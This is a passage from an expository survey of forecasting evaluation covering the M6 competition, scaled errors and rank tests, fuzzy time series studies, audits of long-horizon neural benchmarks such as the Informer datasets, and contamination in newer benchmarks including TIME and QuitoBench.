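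Before each of twelve four-week periods, participants in M6 estimated how likely each asset was to finish in each fifth of a ranking by return. The benchmark gave every asset a 20 per cent chance of finishing in each fifth. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 38 of 163 teams beat the benchmark over the whole competition. Three teams beat it in all twelve periods. If every team had had an even chance of beating the benchmark in each period, the expected number of such teams would be 163/2¹², or about 0.04, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

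The Makridakis Open Forecasting Center still lists M6 as the latest in the series. Other organisations also run live competitions. ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* describes one that started in 2025, in which teams forecast the weather several weeks ahead. Within about six months, 42 teams had joined.

Fuzzy time series methods played no visible part in the M competitions. M1 took place before Song and Chissom introduced them. For the later competitions, neither Hyndman's history nor the 2021 review names a fuzzy method among the benchmarks or winners, and none of the ten best M4 entries was one, though one of the 8,229 M5 participants may still have tried one.

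Developers of fuzzy methods could also have used the competition data without entering. M3 contains 645 yearly series, according to *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing model* (2024), and their median history is 19 years, slightly shorter than the enrolment series. A free software package includes the M1 and M3 data, so researchers who want to show that a method works on short yearly series don't have to rely on data from one university.

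### Putting errors on one scale

Li's figure of 957 for Theta is an average over series in different units, and the series with the largest values dominate it. To give each series a fair say, researchers divide its errors by a measure of how much it usually changes. The most common result is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = (average of |A − F| over the test period) / (average of |Aₜ − Aₜ₋ₘ| over the training period)

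The denominator is the average error of the naive forecast on the training data. For yearly series m is 1, so the naive forecast is the previous year's value. m is usually 4 for quarterly series and 12 for monthly series, so the naive forecast is the value from the same quarter or month a year earlier.

The enrolments can serve as an example. Between 1971 and 1992 the average yearly change was 510 students, ignoring the sign. From 1993 to 2004 Chen's frozen rules missed by an average of 563 students and the naive forecast by 386:

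MASE of Chen's rules = 563 / 510 = 1.10

MASE of the naive forecast = 386 / 510 = 0.76

These numbers have no unit, so a researcher can average them with results for hotel guests or steel production. But a MASE below 1 doesn't prove that a method beats the naive forecast. Here a method that missed by 450 students on average would score 0.88 and still do worse than the naive forecast, because enrolment changed less from year to year in the test period than before it. Researchers should therefore also report the naive forecast's MASE.

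*Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) reports that the first competition to use MASE covered 1,311 tourism series. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* notes that the naive forecast was hard to beat on the yearly series.

M4 combined two measures into an overall weighted average. To calculate it, the organisers divided a method's symmetric percentage error and its MASE by those of the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, then averaged the two ratios. On Ebrahim and colleagues' sample, the result for Smyl's method is

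(7.98 / 9.22 + 0.907 / 1.092) / 2 = 0.848

which means that its errors were about 15 per cent lower than the naive forecast's.

Short histories make scaled errors less reliable. If a series changed little during a few training years, the denominator is small and even a modest forecast error produces a large scaled error. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, with two years of monthly data, the denominator was calculated from only 12 differences. Its standard deviation across the simulated series was a third of its mean, even though the same process generated them all. With 200 months of data, the standard deviation was 9 per cent of the mean.

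### Average ranks

Another way to stop a few series from dominating is to rank the methods on each series and average the ranks. The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. For k methods and N series, its statistic is

χ² = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × Σ (average rank − (k + 1)/2)²

where (k + 1)/2 is the average rank each method would have if none were better than the others.

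Stevenson and Porter's table compares ten methods on one series. The ranks on one series are always the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order, so the statistic is always 9, whichever method comes first. Its expected value when all ten methods are equally good is also 9, so this test cannot detect a difference between the methods from a single series.

If the Friedman test finds a difference, researchers often use the Nemenyi test to see which methods differ. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks exceeds the critical difference:

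CD = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

For ten methods and the 5 per cent level, q is 3.164.

| Number of series | Gap in average rank needed for ten methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 645 | 0.53 |
| 3,003 | 0.25 |

Average ranks among ten methods can differ by at most 9, which is too little to be significant with one or two series. With five series, a method with an average rank of 2 differs significantly only from methods with an average rank above 8.1.

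Even comparisons over many series often cannot identify a single best method. Ebrahim and colleagues ranked 22 methods on their 1,000 series, which gave a critical difference of 1.04. The M4 runner-up had the best average rank, 9.85. If all 22 methods were equally good, each would average 11.5, so the best method ranked only slightly above the middle on a typical series. Nine other methods were within the critical difference of the best, including TimesFM-3 and a plain average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

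A smaller test compared forecasts of 101 US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, which is later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, but in the rank test it differed significantly only from the seasonal naive forecast.

Ranks don't reflect the size of the errors, so a method that usually wins narrowly but occasionally fails badly can come first. A user who must avoid large errors needs to see the scaled errors too.

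### A fuzzy forecaster at Los Alamos

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory who wanted to detect unusual events in satellite sensor data ran an early test of fuzzy forecasting on several datasets. In *Knowledge Fusion*, Burr and Strittmatter (1996) compared a fuzzy forecaster with loess, a statistical smoother, on five simulated and five real datasets.

Loess makes each prediction by fitting a line or curve to the training examples most similar to the new case, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The fuzzy forecaster comes from a 1992 paper by Wang and Mendel and differs from Song and Chissom's method. It divides the range of each input and of the output into overlapping regions, then turns every training example into a rule such as "if the first input is large and the second is small, the output is medium". When two rules conflict, it keeps only the one whose example fits its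 regions best.

Burr and Strittmatter considered this wasteful, because the discarded examples have no influence and the remaining rules replace an exact output with the centre of its region. Chen's method has similar faults, since it forecasts from midpoints and counts repeated transitions only once. They therefore wrote an improved version that averages the actual outputs of all relevant examples. They tried two to six regions and two region shapes, and reported the version with the lowest test error, which gave the fuzzy method an advantage.

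For each of five simulated datasets, Burr and Strittmatter generated 400 examples, trained loess and the fuzzy method on a random half, tested them on the other half, and repeated this ten times. Loess did better on all five. In the third dataset, the output was a linear function of two inputs plus noise with a variance of 0.01, so no method could have an expected MSE below 0.01. Loess had an MSE of about 0.010, and the fuzzy method about 0.032. Burr and Strittmatter had expected loess to do better here because its designers had this kind of data in mind.

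The real datasets were a fairer test. These are the 95 per cent intervals for the MSE:

| Dataset | Time series? | Fuzzy forecaster | Loess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite gamma-ray counts | Yes | 55,798–60,652 | 40,588–42,810 |
| Engine fuel mixture | No | 0.24–0.36 | 0.23–0.32 |
| Ozone in New York | No | 0.24–0.29 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Bond yields (× 10⁻⁷) | Yes | 711–4,921 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Cars' fuel consumption | No | 0.13–0.21 | 0.14–0.21 |

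Loess was clearly better on both time series. The other three results were close, and the fuzzy method was very slightly ahead on one. The gap on bond yields is probably so large because one bond's yield almost determines the other's, so even six regions per input are much too coarse.

Four wins out of five would not be significant on a sign test. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because the ten random splits reuse the same observations. Random splitting also meant that both methods could learn from days later than the ones they predicted, so the results are better evidence about curve fitting than about forecasting. Even so, the study used held-out data and a strong statistical method for comparison, which most enrolment papers do not.

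Burr and Strittmatter also defended fuzzy logic, writing that its methods were "never intended to compete with statistical methods on numeric data" but were for cases with only expert opinion or verbal information. Song and Chissom had similar aims when they defined fuzzy time series for observations in words. The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't support claims of higher accuracy on student counts. A better test of the original idea would use verbal reports and compare fuzzy rules with statistical methods for categorical data. Burr and Strittmatter did not run such a test, though they suspected that statistical methods would often be superior there too.

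### Recent fuzzy methods on several series

Some papers now test fuzzy time series methods on more than one series. *Forecasting in Non-stationary Environments with Fuzzy Time Series* (de Lima e Silva, Severiano Junior and colleagues, 2020) uses eight artificial series and nine financial ones. Its method shifts and stretches its fuzzy sets when its recent errors suggest that the series has changed. The paper also shows on the NASDAQ share index that most earlier fuzzy models become useless once values leave the range of the training data, as Chen's rules did when Alabama's enrolment passed 20,000. But it compares its method only with two other ways of updating fuzzy models, so the results can show that the method is a better way to update them, but not that it forecasts better than a simple statistical method.

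*A New Hybrid Recurrent Intuitionistic Fuzzy Time Series Forecasting Method* (2025) uses a sounder procedure than most enrolment papers. It divides each series into training, validation and test periods, chooses settings on the validation period and repeats the final training from 30 random starts. The new method had the lowest average error on five of eight series. A plain fuzzy method, apparently Chen's from 1996, did best on the series for freshwater use outside the OECD countries, where the new method's error was 52 per cent higher.

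The four methods differed significantly in the Friedman test (p = 0.034), but in the follow-up test the new method was significantly better than only one of its three rivals (p = 0.042). All three rivals were fuzzy methods. The omission of exponential smoothing and the naive forecast is strange, because the new method contains exponential smoothing as a component and, as the paper points out, can turn into a naive forecast. The paper could easily have reported the errors of both.

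Li's study comes much closer to the comparison missing from the enrolment literature. It compares a neural network that uses fuzzy intervals with exponential smoothing, Theta, ARIMA and several other neural networks on 43 datasets, including data from M1, M3 and M4. The new method had the lowest error on most datasets. On M1, it ranked first for quarterly and monthly series, but at least two other methods did better on yearly series. On monthly tourism data, ten of the 13 other methods did better, including Theta and ARIMA.

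Some of the new method's gains are far larger than the usual gaps between good methods in competitions. On Australian electricity demand, its error was 82 per cent lower than that of the next best method, a well-known neural network called N-BEATS.

Li set the fuzzy range using statistics of the "complete time series". If this includes the test period, the method used some information about the future, though probably too little to explain a gap of that size. The algorithm otherwise uses its own forecasts as inputs to avoid such a leak. The table also gives one rival, Prophet, exactly the same error on M1's quarterly and monthly series, which looks like a copying mistake. The comparison needs to be rerun before it is treated as evidence that fuzzy intervals improve forecasts. The rerun would also have to compare the network with and without them, since the improvement could come from the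 neural network alone.

### When series are not independent

Sign tests, the Friedman test and the Nemenyi test all treat each series as independent evidence. In the 2025 study, four of the eight series were opening prices of the same cryptocurrency index, and two measured New York City's water use, once in total and once per person. If the eight series counted as four, the gap in average rank needed for significance would rise from 1.7 to 2.3. The paper's one significant result only just passed the lower threshold.

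Financial data can overlap even more closely. De Lima e Silva and colleagues use nine real series, including the exchange rates between euros and dollars, euros and pounds, and pounds and dollars. Any two of these rates almost exactly determine the third.

The same problem affects much larger collections. Suppose that the loss differentials on any two of N series have a correlation of ρ. The average then carries about as much information as this number of independent series:

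N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

M3's 3,003 series would count as about 97 independent series if the correlation were 0.01, and as only about ten if it were 0.1, at which point adding more series would hardly help. The true correlation in M3 is probably low, because its series come from different fields and have different lengths. It could be much higher in M5, whose products were all on sale in the same ten stores during the same 28 days.

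### Averages and the user's own problem

The M4 organisers chose the winners by average accuracy over the whole collection, and 48,000 of its 100,000 series were monthly. A method could therefore rank highly without forecasting hourly data well. Li's table compares automatic exponential smoothing with a pooled regression, which fits one equation to all the series. Exponential smoothing is slightly more accurate on M4's monthly and quarterly series, but on the hourly series its error is 13 times that of the regression.

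The amount of history also affects the comparison. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated their M4 test with only the last 24 months of each series. ARIMA's average error was 14 per cent higher than that of TiRex, a pretrained model, compared with 3 per cent higher when both had the full history. The short-history result is the relevant one for a planner with two years of monthly data, although some pretrained models may have seen M4 data in training.

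A whole collection of series may also differ from the user's problem. *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, a commentary by forecasting practitioners at Google, observes that the competition differed from the problems they worked on. The series in the Kaggle contests that Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed were harder to predict than those in M3 and M4, and many included periods with no sales. M5's organisers warn that results from its ten American stores might not apply to a Chinese grocer, or even to another American one in a different year. But cross-learning did well in M4, M5 and the other Kaggle contests, so some broad findings do apply across collections.

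Ebrahim and colleagues tested whether results on series with similar features could predict how two forecasting methods would compare on a new series. They described each series by how predictable it was, the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern, and how closely each change resembled the one before. They then used the ten most similar simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA on each real M4 series. The correlation between the predicted and actual results was only 0.06. Other features or a different collection might work better, but a general resemblance to the test data was not enough for a user to choose between these two methods.

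The most relevant collection for a university planner would be enrolment series from many universities, with test periods that don't all fall in the same few years. The planner could then see how often a method beats the naive forecast at other universities, and whether it does so at those of similar size and history.

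## Audits of the benchmarks used in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually test forecasting methods on far more data than 22 enrolments. Their largest benchmarks contain millions of values, and the researchers keep the later part of each series for testing. Since 2022, several groups have examined these benchmarks and how researchers report results on them.

### The Informer datasets

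*Informer* (2020) introduced a neural network for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead and data that much of the field still uses. The network is a Transformer, a type that weighs the relations between all pairs of elements in a sequence and had worked well on language. The paper tested it on the electricity use of 321 customers, on weather at nearly 1,600 places in the United States, and on new data from two Chinese counties, known as ETT. ETT records six measures of power load and the oil temperature of electricity transformers (unrelated to the neural networks).

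Informer had the lowest error in 33 of 50 comparisons when it forecast all the variables together. The methods it was compared with did not include a naive forecast.

Later researchers added road traffic, exchange rates and cases of flu-like illness. They also replaced the American weather data with one year of German data, which has the same name, so the "Weather" errors in older and newer papers are not comparable. Informer's horizons had ranged from 24 to 960 steps, but 96, 192, 336 and 720 became standard. The sizes below come from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*

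| Dataset | Series | Time points | Period covered | Length of 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 and ETTh2 | 7 each | 17,420 | 2 years | 30 days |
| ETTm1 and ETTm2 | 7 each | 69,680 | 2 years | 7.5 days |
| Traffic | 862 | 17,544 | 2 years | 30 days |
| Electricity | 321 | 26,304 | 3 years | 30 days |
| Weather | 21 | 52,696 | 1 year | 5 days |
| Exchange rates | 8 | 7,588 | about 21 years | about 2 years |
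| Flu-like illness | 7 | 966 | 18.5 years | not used |

The four ETT datasets cover only two places. *TCCT* (2021), a paper on another Transformer, explains that ETTm1 and ETTm2 come from the same sources as ETTh1 and ETTh2. They have readings every 15 minutes instead of every hour, so they have exactly four times as many time points.

There are also fewer separate test periods than the number of time points suggests. Informer's test data for ETT cover four months. Starting a new 720-hour forecast every hour gives about 2,160 forecasts, but only four fit in that period without overlapping. One unusual week affects hundreds of the 2,160 errors.

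Researchers rescale each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before they calculate errors. If the test months resemble the rest of the data, always forecasting the mean gives a mean squared error (MSE) of about 1. Informer's MSE on ETTh2 was 3.467 for forecasts 720 hours ahead. The test months may have been unusual, and the error of a naive forecast on the same months would have helped to show whether they were.

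### A linear model against the Transformers

Zeng and colleagues added the missing baselines. They argued that Transformers suit language better than measurements, because attention ignores the order of its inputs unless the designer encodes that order. Order carries most of the information in a series of temperatures.

Their alternative has a single layer and forecasts each future value as a weighted sum of past values:

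forecast h steps ahead = w₁ × latest value + w₂ × value before it + … + w_L × oldest value

Each horizon h has its own weights, which all the series in a dataset share. With 336 past values and 96 future ones, the model has 32,256 weights. DLinear, a variant, splits the past values into a smooth trend and a remainder, applies a linear layer to each and adds the results.

These are the MSEs for forecasts up to 96 steps ahead. FEDformer was generally the strongest of the five Transformers in the comparison.

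| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |

The naive forecast beat all five Transformers at every horizon on exchange rates, and it beat Informer at every horizon on Weather. It did badly on Electricity and Traffic because it repeats the value from a single hour through the days that follow. The value from the same hour a day earlier would have been a fairer baseline for those two datasets.

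This influential table contains errors. An MSE cannot be smaller than the square of the average absolute error on the same forecasts. For Pyraformer, one of the Transformers, Zeng and colleagues report an average absolute error of 2.012 on flu-like illness 24 weeks ahead, so its MSE must be at least 4.05. They print 1.420, which would make Pyraformer better than all their linear models. One of Pyraformer's results on exchange rates is impossible for the same reason. Neither mistake changes the overall finding.

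Much of the linear model's advantage came from using a longer history. Zeng and colleagues found that a longer history lowered the linear models' errors but left most Transformers' errors unchanged or raised them. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, later ran DLinear with only 96 past values. Its MSE was 0.195 on Electricity, 0.648 on Traffic and 0.196 on Weather, so it would have beaten FEDformer's published results only on Weather. Being able to use more history is a real advantage, but comparing the models on equally short histories would have hidden it.

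Transformers have since improved. PatchTST, published in 2023, cuts each series into short segments and treats each segment as one element. Moretti and colleagues compared it with DLinear and a local linear regression, which fits a separate equation to each series, giving all three the same inputs and tuning. The table shows the MSEs for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Dataset | DLinear | Local linear regression | PatchTST |
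|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.125 |
| Traffic | 0.407 | 0.426 | 0.345 |
| Weather | 0.173 | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| Solar power | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.197 |

PatchTST's MSE was 11 to 20 per cent lower than DLinear's, so the 2022 result is no longer an argument against Transformers in general. But local linear regression had the lowest MSE on Weather of all the methods compared, although PatchTST had a lower mean absolute error. Moretti and colleagues think separate equations work well on Weather because its 21 series measure different quantities.

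Linear methods have also improved, partly through better fitting. Toner and Darlow showed in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* that several popular variants are equivalent to ordinary linear regression. Solving the regression exactly, instead of training it step by step, gave better forecasts in 72 per cent of their combinations of dataset and horizon. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned linear regression beats even the pretrained model Chronos Base on GIFT-Eval, a much larger benchmark.

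### Five winners on the same data

The papers introducing newer models reported that PatchTST had the lowest MSE in 87.5 per cent of comparisons, TimeMixer in up to 93.8 per cent and TimeXer in 85.7 per cent. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, compared these three models with DLinear and iTransformer on 14 datasets. They tried up to 40 combinations of settings for each model, chose the best on validation data and trained the final version three times. In all, they trained over 3,500 networks.

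iTransformer had the lowest average MSE, 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Most of its lead came from MotorImagery, a single dataset. Without it the four averages lay between 0.48 and 0.51. TimeMixer's average was over 2,400 because its training sometimes failed on exchange rates.

Removing one of the four horizons also changed the winner. On six of the datasets, TimeXer came first when either the 96-step or the 192-step horizon was removed, iTransformer when the 720-step horizon was removed, and DLinear when the 336-step horizon was removed. The averages imply that DLinear's MSE was about 0.68 at 336 steps but 0.47 at 720. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so DLinear may have won more because its removed 336-step results were unusually poor than because it did well at the other horizons.

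Brigato and colleagues then built a model, iPatch, to show how easily a new method can appear to be the best. It had the best average rank of the six models, 3.07, and the second-lowest average MSE. But the models did not differ significantly (Friedman test, p = 0.95).

That p-value does not show that the models are equally good. With six models and 14 datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by about 2.0 for the difference to be significant in the Nemenyi test, and here the average ranks ranged only from 3.07 to 3.71. The datasets also include all four versions of ETT, so they come from fewer than 14 independent sources.

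Brigato and colleagues claim one real improvement. iPatch, a modified iTransformer, beat the original on 11 of the 14 datasets, at a stated significance level of 0.05. However, an exact two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.057, and this was one of 15 possible pairs of models, so the evidence for the improvement is weaker than they suggest. The journal version of their study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extended the comparison to eight models and about 5,000 networks and reached the same general conclusion.

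Unequal tuning can produce larger differences than those between good models. In Brigato and colleagues' tests, tuning lowered DLinear's MSE on Weather by 15 per cent at the shortest horizon. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) reports that with 96 past values, a version of Crossformer did much better than a version of TimeMixer, but with 336 it did worse.

### Why a model wins

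Even a fair ranking may not show which part of a model made it better. A paper may describe a new kind of attention, but its model may also receive information that its rivals lack. Moretti and colleagues tested this by changing one feature at a time on four datasets.

Papers often directly compare models that receive the hour or day with each observation and models that don't. Adding this information to PatchTST lowered its MSE on solar power from 0.225 to 0.196, a 13 per cent reduction, with no change to how the network processes a series.

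Models also differ in whether they have some parameters for each individual series. These can help a model that otherwise treats all series alike learn how, for example, one electricity customer differs from another. TimeMixer has such parameters in its code, and removing them raised its MSE on Electricity from 0.151 to 0.180. Adding them to a plain Transformer made it worse on Traffic.

Moretti and colleagues also removed the part of iTransformer that relates the series to one another, which was its main new idea. The MSE barely changed on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power. On these datasets, iTransformer's accuracy does not seem to depend on relating the series to one another.

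They recommend that authors publish a standard list of such choices with each model and vary one at a time when testing a new component. Researchers who want to build on a winning idea need both steps, though a user who needs only the most accurate forecasts could reasonably skip them.

### Small gains and what they are worth

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, question whether reducing errors on these datasets is a useful goal. Their paper is mainly an argument, with an illustrative table of three unnamed methods from 2025. On ETTm1 at 96 steps, the three MSEs are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. At all four horizons on ETTm1, method A has the lowest MSE but method B has the lowest average absolute error.

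Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also plotted DLinear's best, typical and worst forecasts of oil temperature on ETTm2. The three look very different, which an average does not show. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest that researchers also check whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they help people make decisions. An energy planner, for example, may care more about the trend than about brief fluctuations.

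These audits do not show that the current rankings lead users to worse decisions. A planner who loses money in proportion to the squared error should want the lowest MSE, however small the improvement. But an MSE that is 0.001 lower is weak evidence of progress when tuning alone can change a model's error by 15 per cent.

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that accuracy on clean data can be a poor guide to how well a model handles corrupted data. The researchers corrupted the past values given to 21 models, imitating problems such as faulty sensors and sudden changes in how a system behaves. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, and the second most accurate became the worst on corrupted data. The researchers placed the faults where they expected forecasts to depend most on the data, so the results describe bad cases rather than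 average performance in use.

### How a pretrained model may have seen the answers

Pretrained forecasting models have added another problem, contamination, which means that the training data contain the test data or information about them. It can happen without any mistake in the test itself:

1. A developer collects a large number of series, many of them from public repositories, and trains a model on them.
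2. A tester chooses a public series as a benchmark and gives the model only its earlier part.
3. The model forecasts the later part, and the tester compares the forecast with the actual values.
4. If the later part was also in the developer's collection, the model may partly reproduce what it learned instead of forecasting.

Related series can reveal what happened in the test period even after exact copies are removed. Suppose a developer trains a model on enrolments at many American universities up to 1992, but leaves out the University of Alabama. If the model is then tested on Alabama's enrolment from 1988 to 1992, it may already have learned from the other universities that enrolments rose in those years. Similarly, a model tested on one town's electricity use during a heatwave could have learned from neighbouring towns' use during the same heatwave.

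The simplest protection is a date limit, which means testing only on values from after the model's training data ends, so that neither copies nor related series can reveal them. But developers don't always publish what they trained on, and the limit must be later than the training data of every model in the comparison. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) point out in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that any released benchmark can enter the next round of training. They describe date limits and private test sets as necessary but "reactive".

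The proposed remedy is to alter the past values at test time, as *TS-Fault* does, so that a model can't have seen exactly the same input. This would make recall harder, but *TS-Fault* still scores forecasts against the real future values, so a model that recognised the series despite the changes could benefit from having seen those values.

### GIFT-Eval, fev-bench, TIME and QuitoBench

Recent benchmarks deal with contamination in different ways. According to Zhao and colleagues, GIFT-Eval relies on researchers to keep its test data out of training, while fev-bench acknowledges the risk but does not remove it. TIME and QuitoBench, both from 2026, use data that earlier benchmarks rarely or never contained.

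| | TIME | QuitoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 datasets, 98 forecasting tasks | 1,290 series, 18 test settings |
| Source | Governments, firms, universities, open repositories and competitions | Alipay, a Chinese payment platform |
| Horizons | Chosen for each dataset | 48, 288 and 512 steps |
| Models tested | 12 pretrained models | 3 pretrained, 5 other neural networks, 2 simple baselines |

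Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) created TIME because they thought other benchmarks mainly reused old public data and checked it too little. They also object to using the same horizons, such as 720 steps, for all data. GIFT-Eval sets its horizons according to how often a series is measured, but they consider this too mechanical. For TIME, they used expert knowledge and language models to choose horizons that make sense to someone using the forecasts.

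A program first checks each TIME dataset for missing times, extreme values and series that look like pure noise, and people then decide what to keep. This removes faulty data, but discarding series that appear unpredictable could make forecasting look easier than it is. Qiao and colleagues describe the benchmark as free from leakage. That seems too strong, because some of the data came from open repositories and related series may have been public. They disclose that two of them work for Datadog, which developed one of the tested models.

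Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *QUITOBENCH*, criticise GIFT-Eval for different reasons. Half of its series have fewer than 200 time points, which is too short for studying models that need long histories. Just over half of its series also belong to one type, with little trend, little seasonal pattern and low predictability. Xue and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a popular set of ETT, Electricity, Weather and traffic data, where one type accounts for 65.8 or 76.2 per cent of the series (the paper gives both figures).

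QuitoBench has about 160 series of each of eight types, defined by whether trend, seasonal pattern and predictability are high or low, so an average over the benchmark can't mainly reflect one type. However, a university planner with 20 annual figures would learn more from GIFT-Eval's short series, because every series in QuitoBench has at least 5,900 time points.

Because Alipay's traffic data had not been public, a pretrained model is unlikely to have seen the test series. Xue and colleagues say their design also eliminates leakage through related series. That is harder to guarantee, because events such as holidays affect other companies' traffic too.

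The drawback of this protection is that all 1,290 series come from one company, and all their test data cover the same 23 days in July and August 2023. At the longest horizon, each forecast of hourly data covers more than 21 of those days. Xue and colleagues report 232,200 results (1,290 series times 18 settings times ten models), but an unusual event at Alipay in that period could affect a large share of them.

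Crossformer, a fairly small neural network, had the lowest average absolute error at 0.279, compared with 0.314 for Chronos-2, the best pretrained model, and 0.675 for a seasonal naive forecast. Crossformer had an advantage because it had been trained on earlier data from the same platform and the pretrained models had not. Xue and colleagues therefore trained TimesFM-2.5, a predecessor of TimesFM-3, on Alipay data, but its error was still higher than Crossformer's. Networks trained at Alipay did better when given 96 past values, while pretrained models did better with 576 or more.

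### What size solves, and why researchers share benchmarks

A large benchmark makes it practical to keep separate data for training, tuning and testing, and it can reveal differences that would not be detectable from 21 errors. On QuitoBench, the best neural network's error is less than half that of the seasonal naive forecast, across many kinds of series. This is good evidence that the network forecasts Alipay's traffic better than the seasonal naive method does.

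More data from the same source would do little to show whether the result holds elsewhere, and a larger benchmark does not correct unequal tuning, a missing baseline or the bias from reused test data. It can also increase the risk of contamination, because the easiest way to build a large benchmark is to combine public datasets that model developers also use.

Shared benchmarks are still useful. According to Qiao and colleagues, before the Informer datasets became standard, neural forecasting papers typically used four to six datasets, which varied between studies, and had no common procedure. With shared data and test periods, readers can compare papers and other researchers can try to reproduce results. The computing requirements are also low enough for small research groups, since *Informer*'s experiments ran on a single graphics processor with 32 GB of memory.

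Moretti and colleagues argue that relying on competition on shared data to drive progress, without studying each component, is "extremely brittle" because it can reward a model for the wrong reason. They acknowledge that this approach worked for image recognition and that the Makridakis competitions helped to show the value of learning from many series at once.

Shared data also made that criticism possible. Zeng and colleagues could test a one-layer model against published Transformer results because the datasets and procedures were already standard. They took most of the Transformers' error figures from an earlier paper, which saved them from retraining every Transformer but meant they inherited the earlier choices of settings. Brigato and colleagues later retrained the newer models themselves, which took thousands of training runs but removed the uncertainty about inherited settings.
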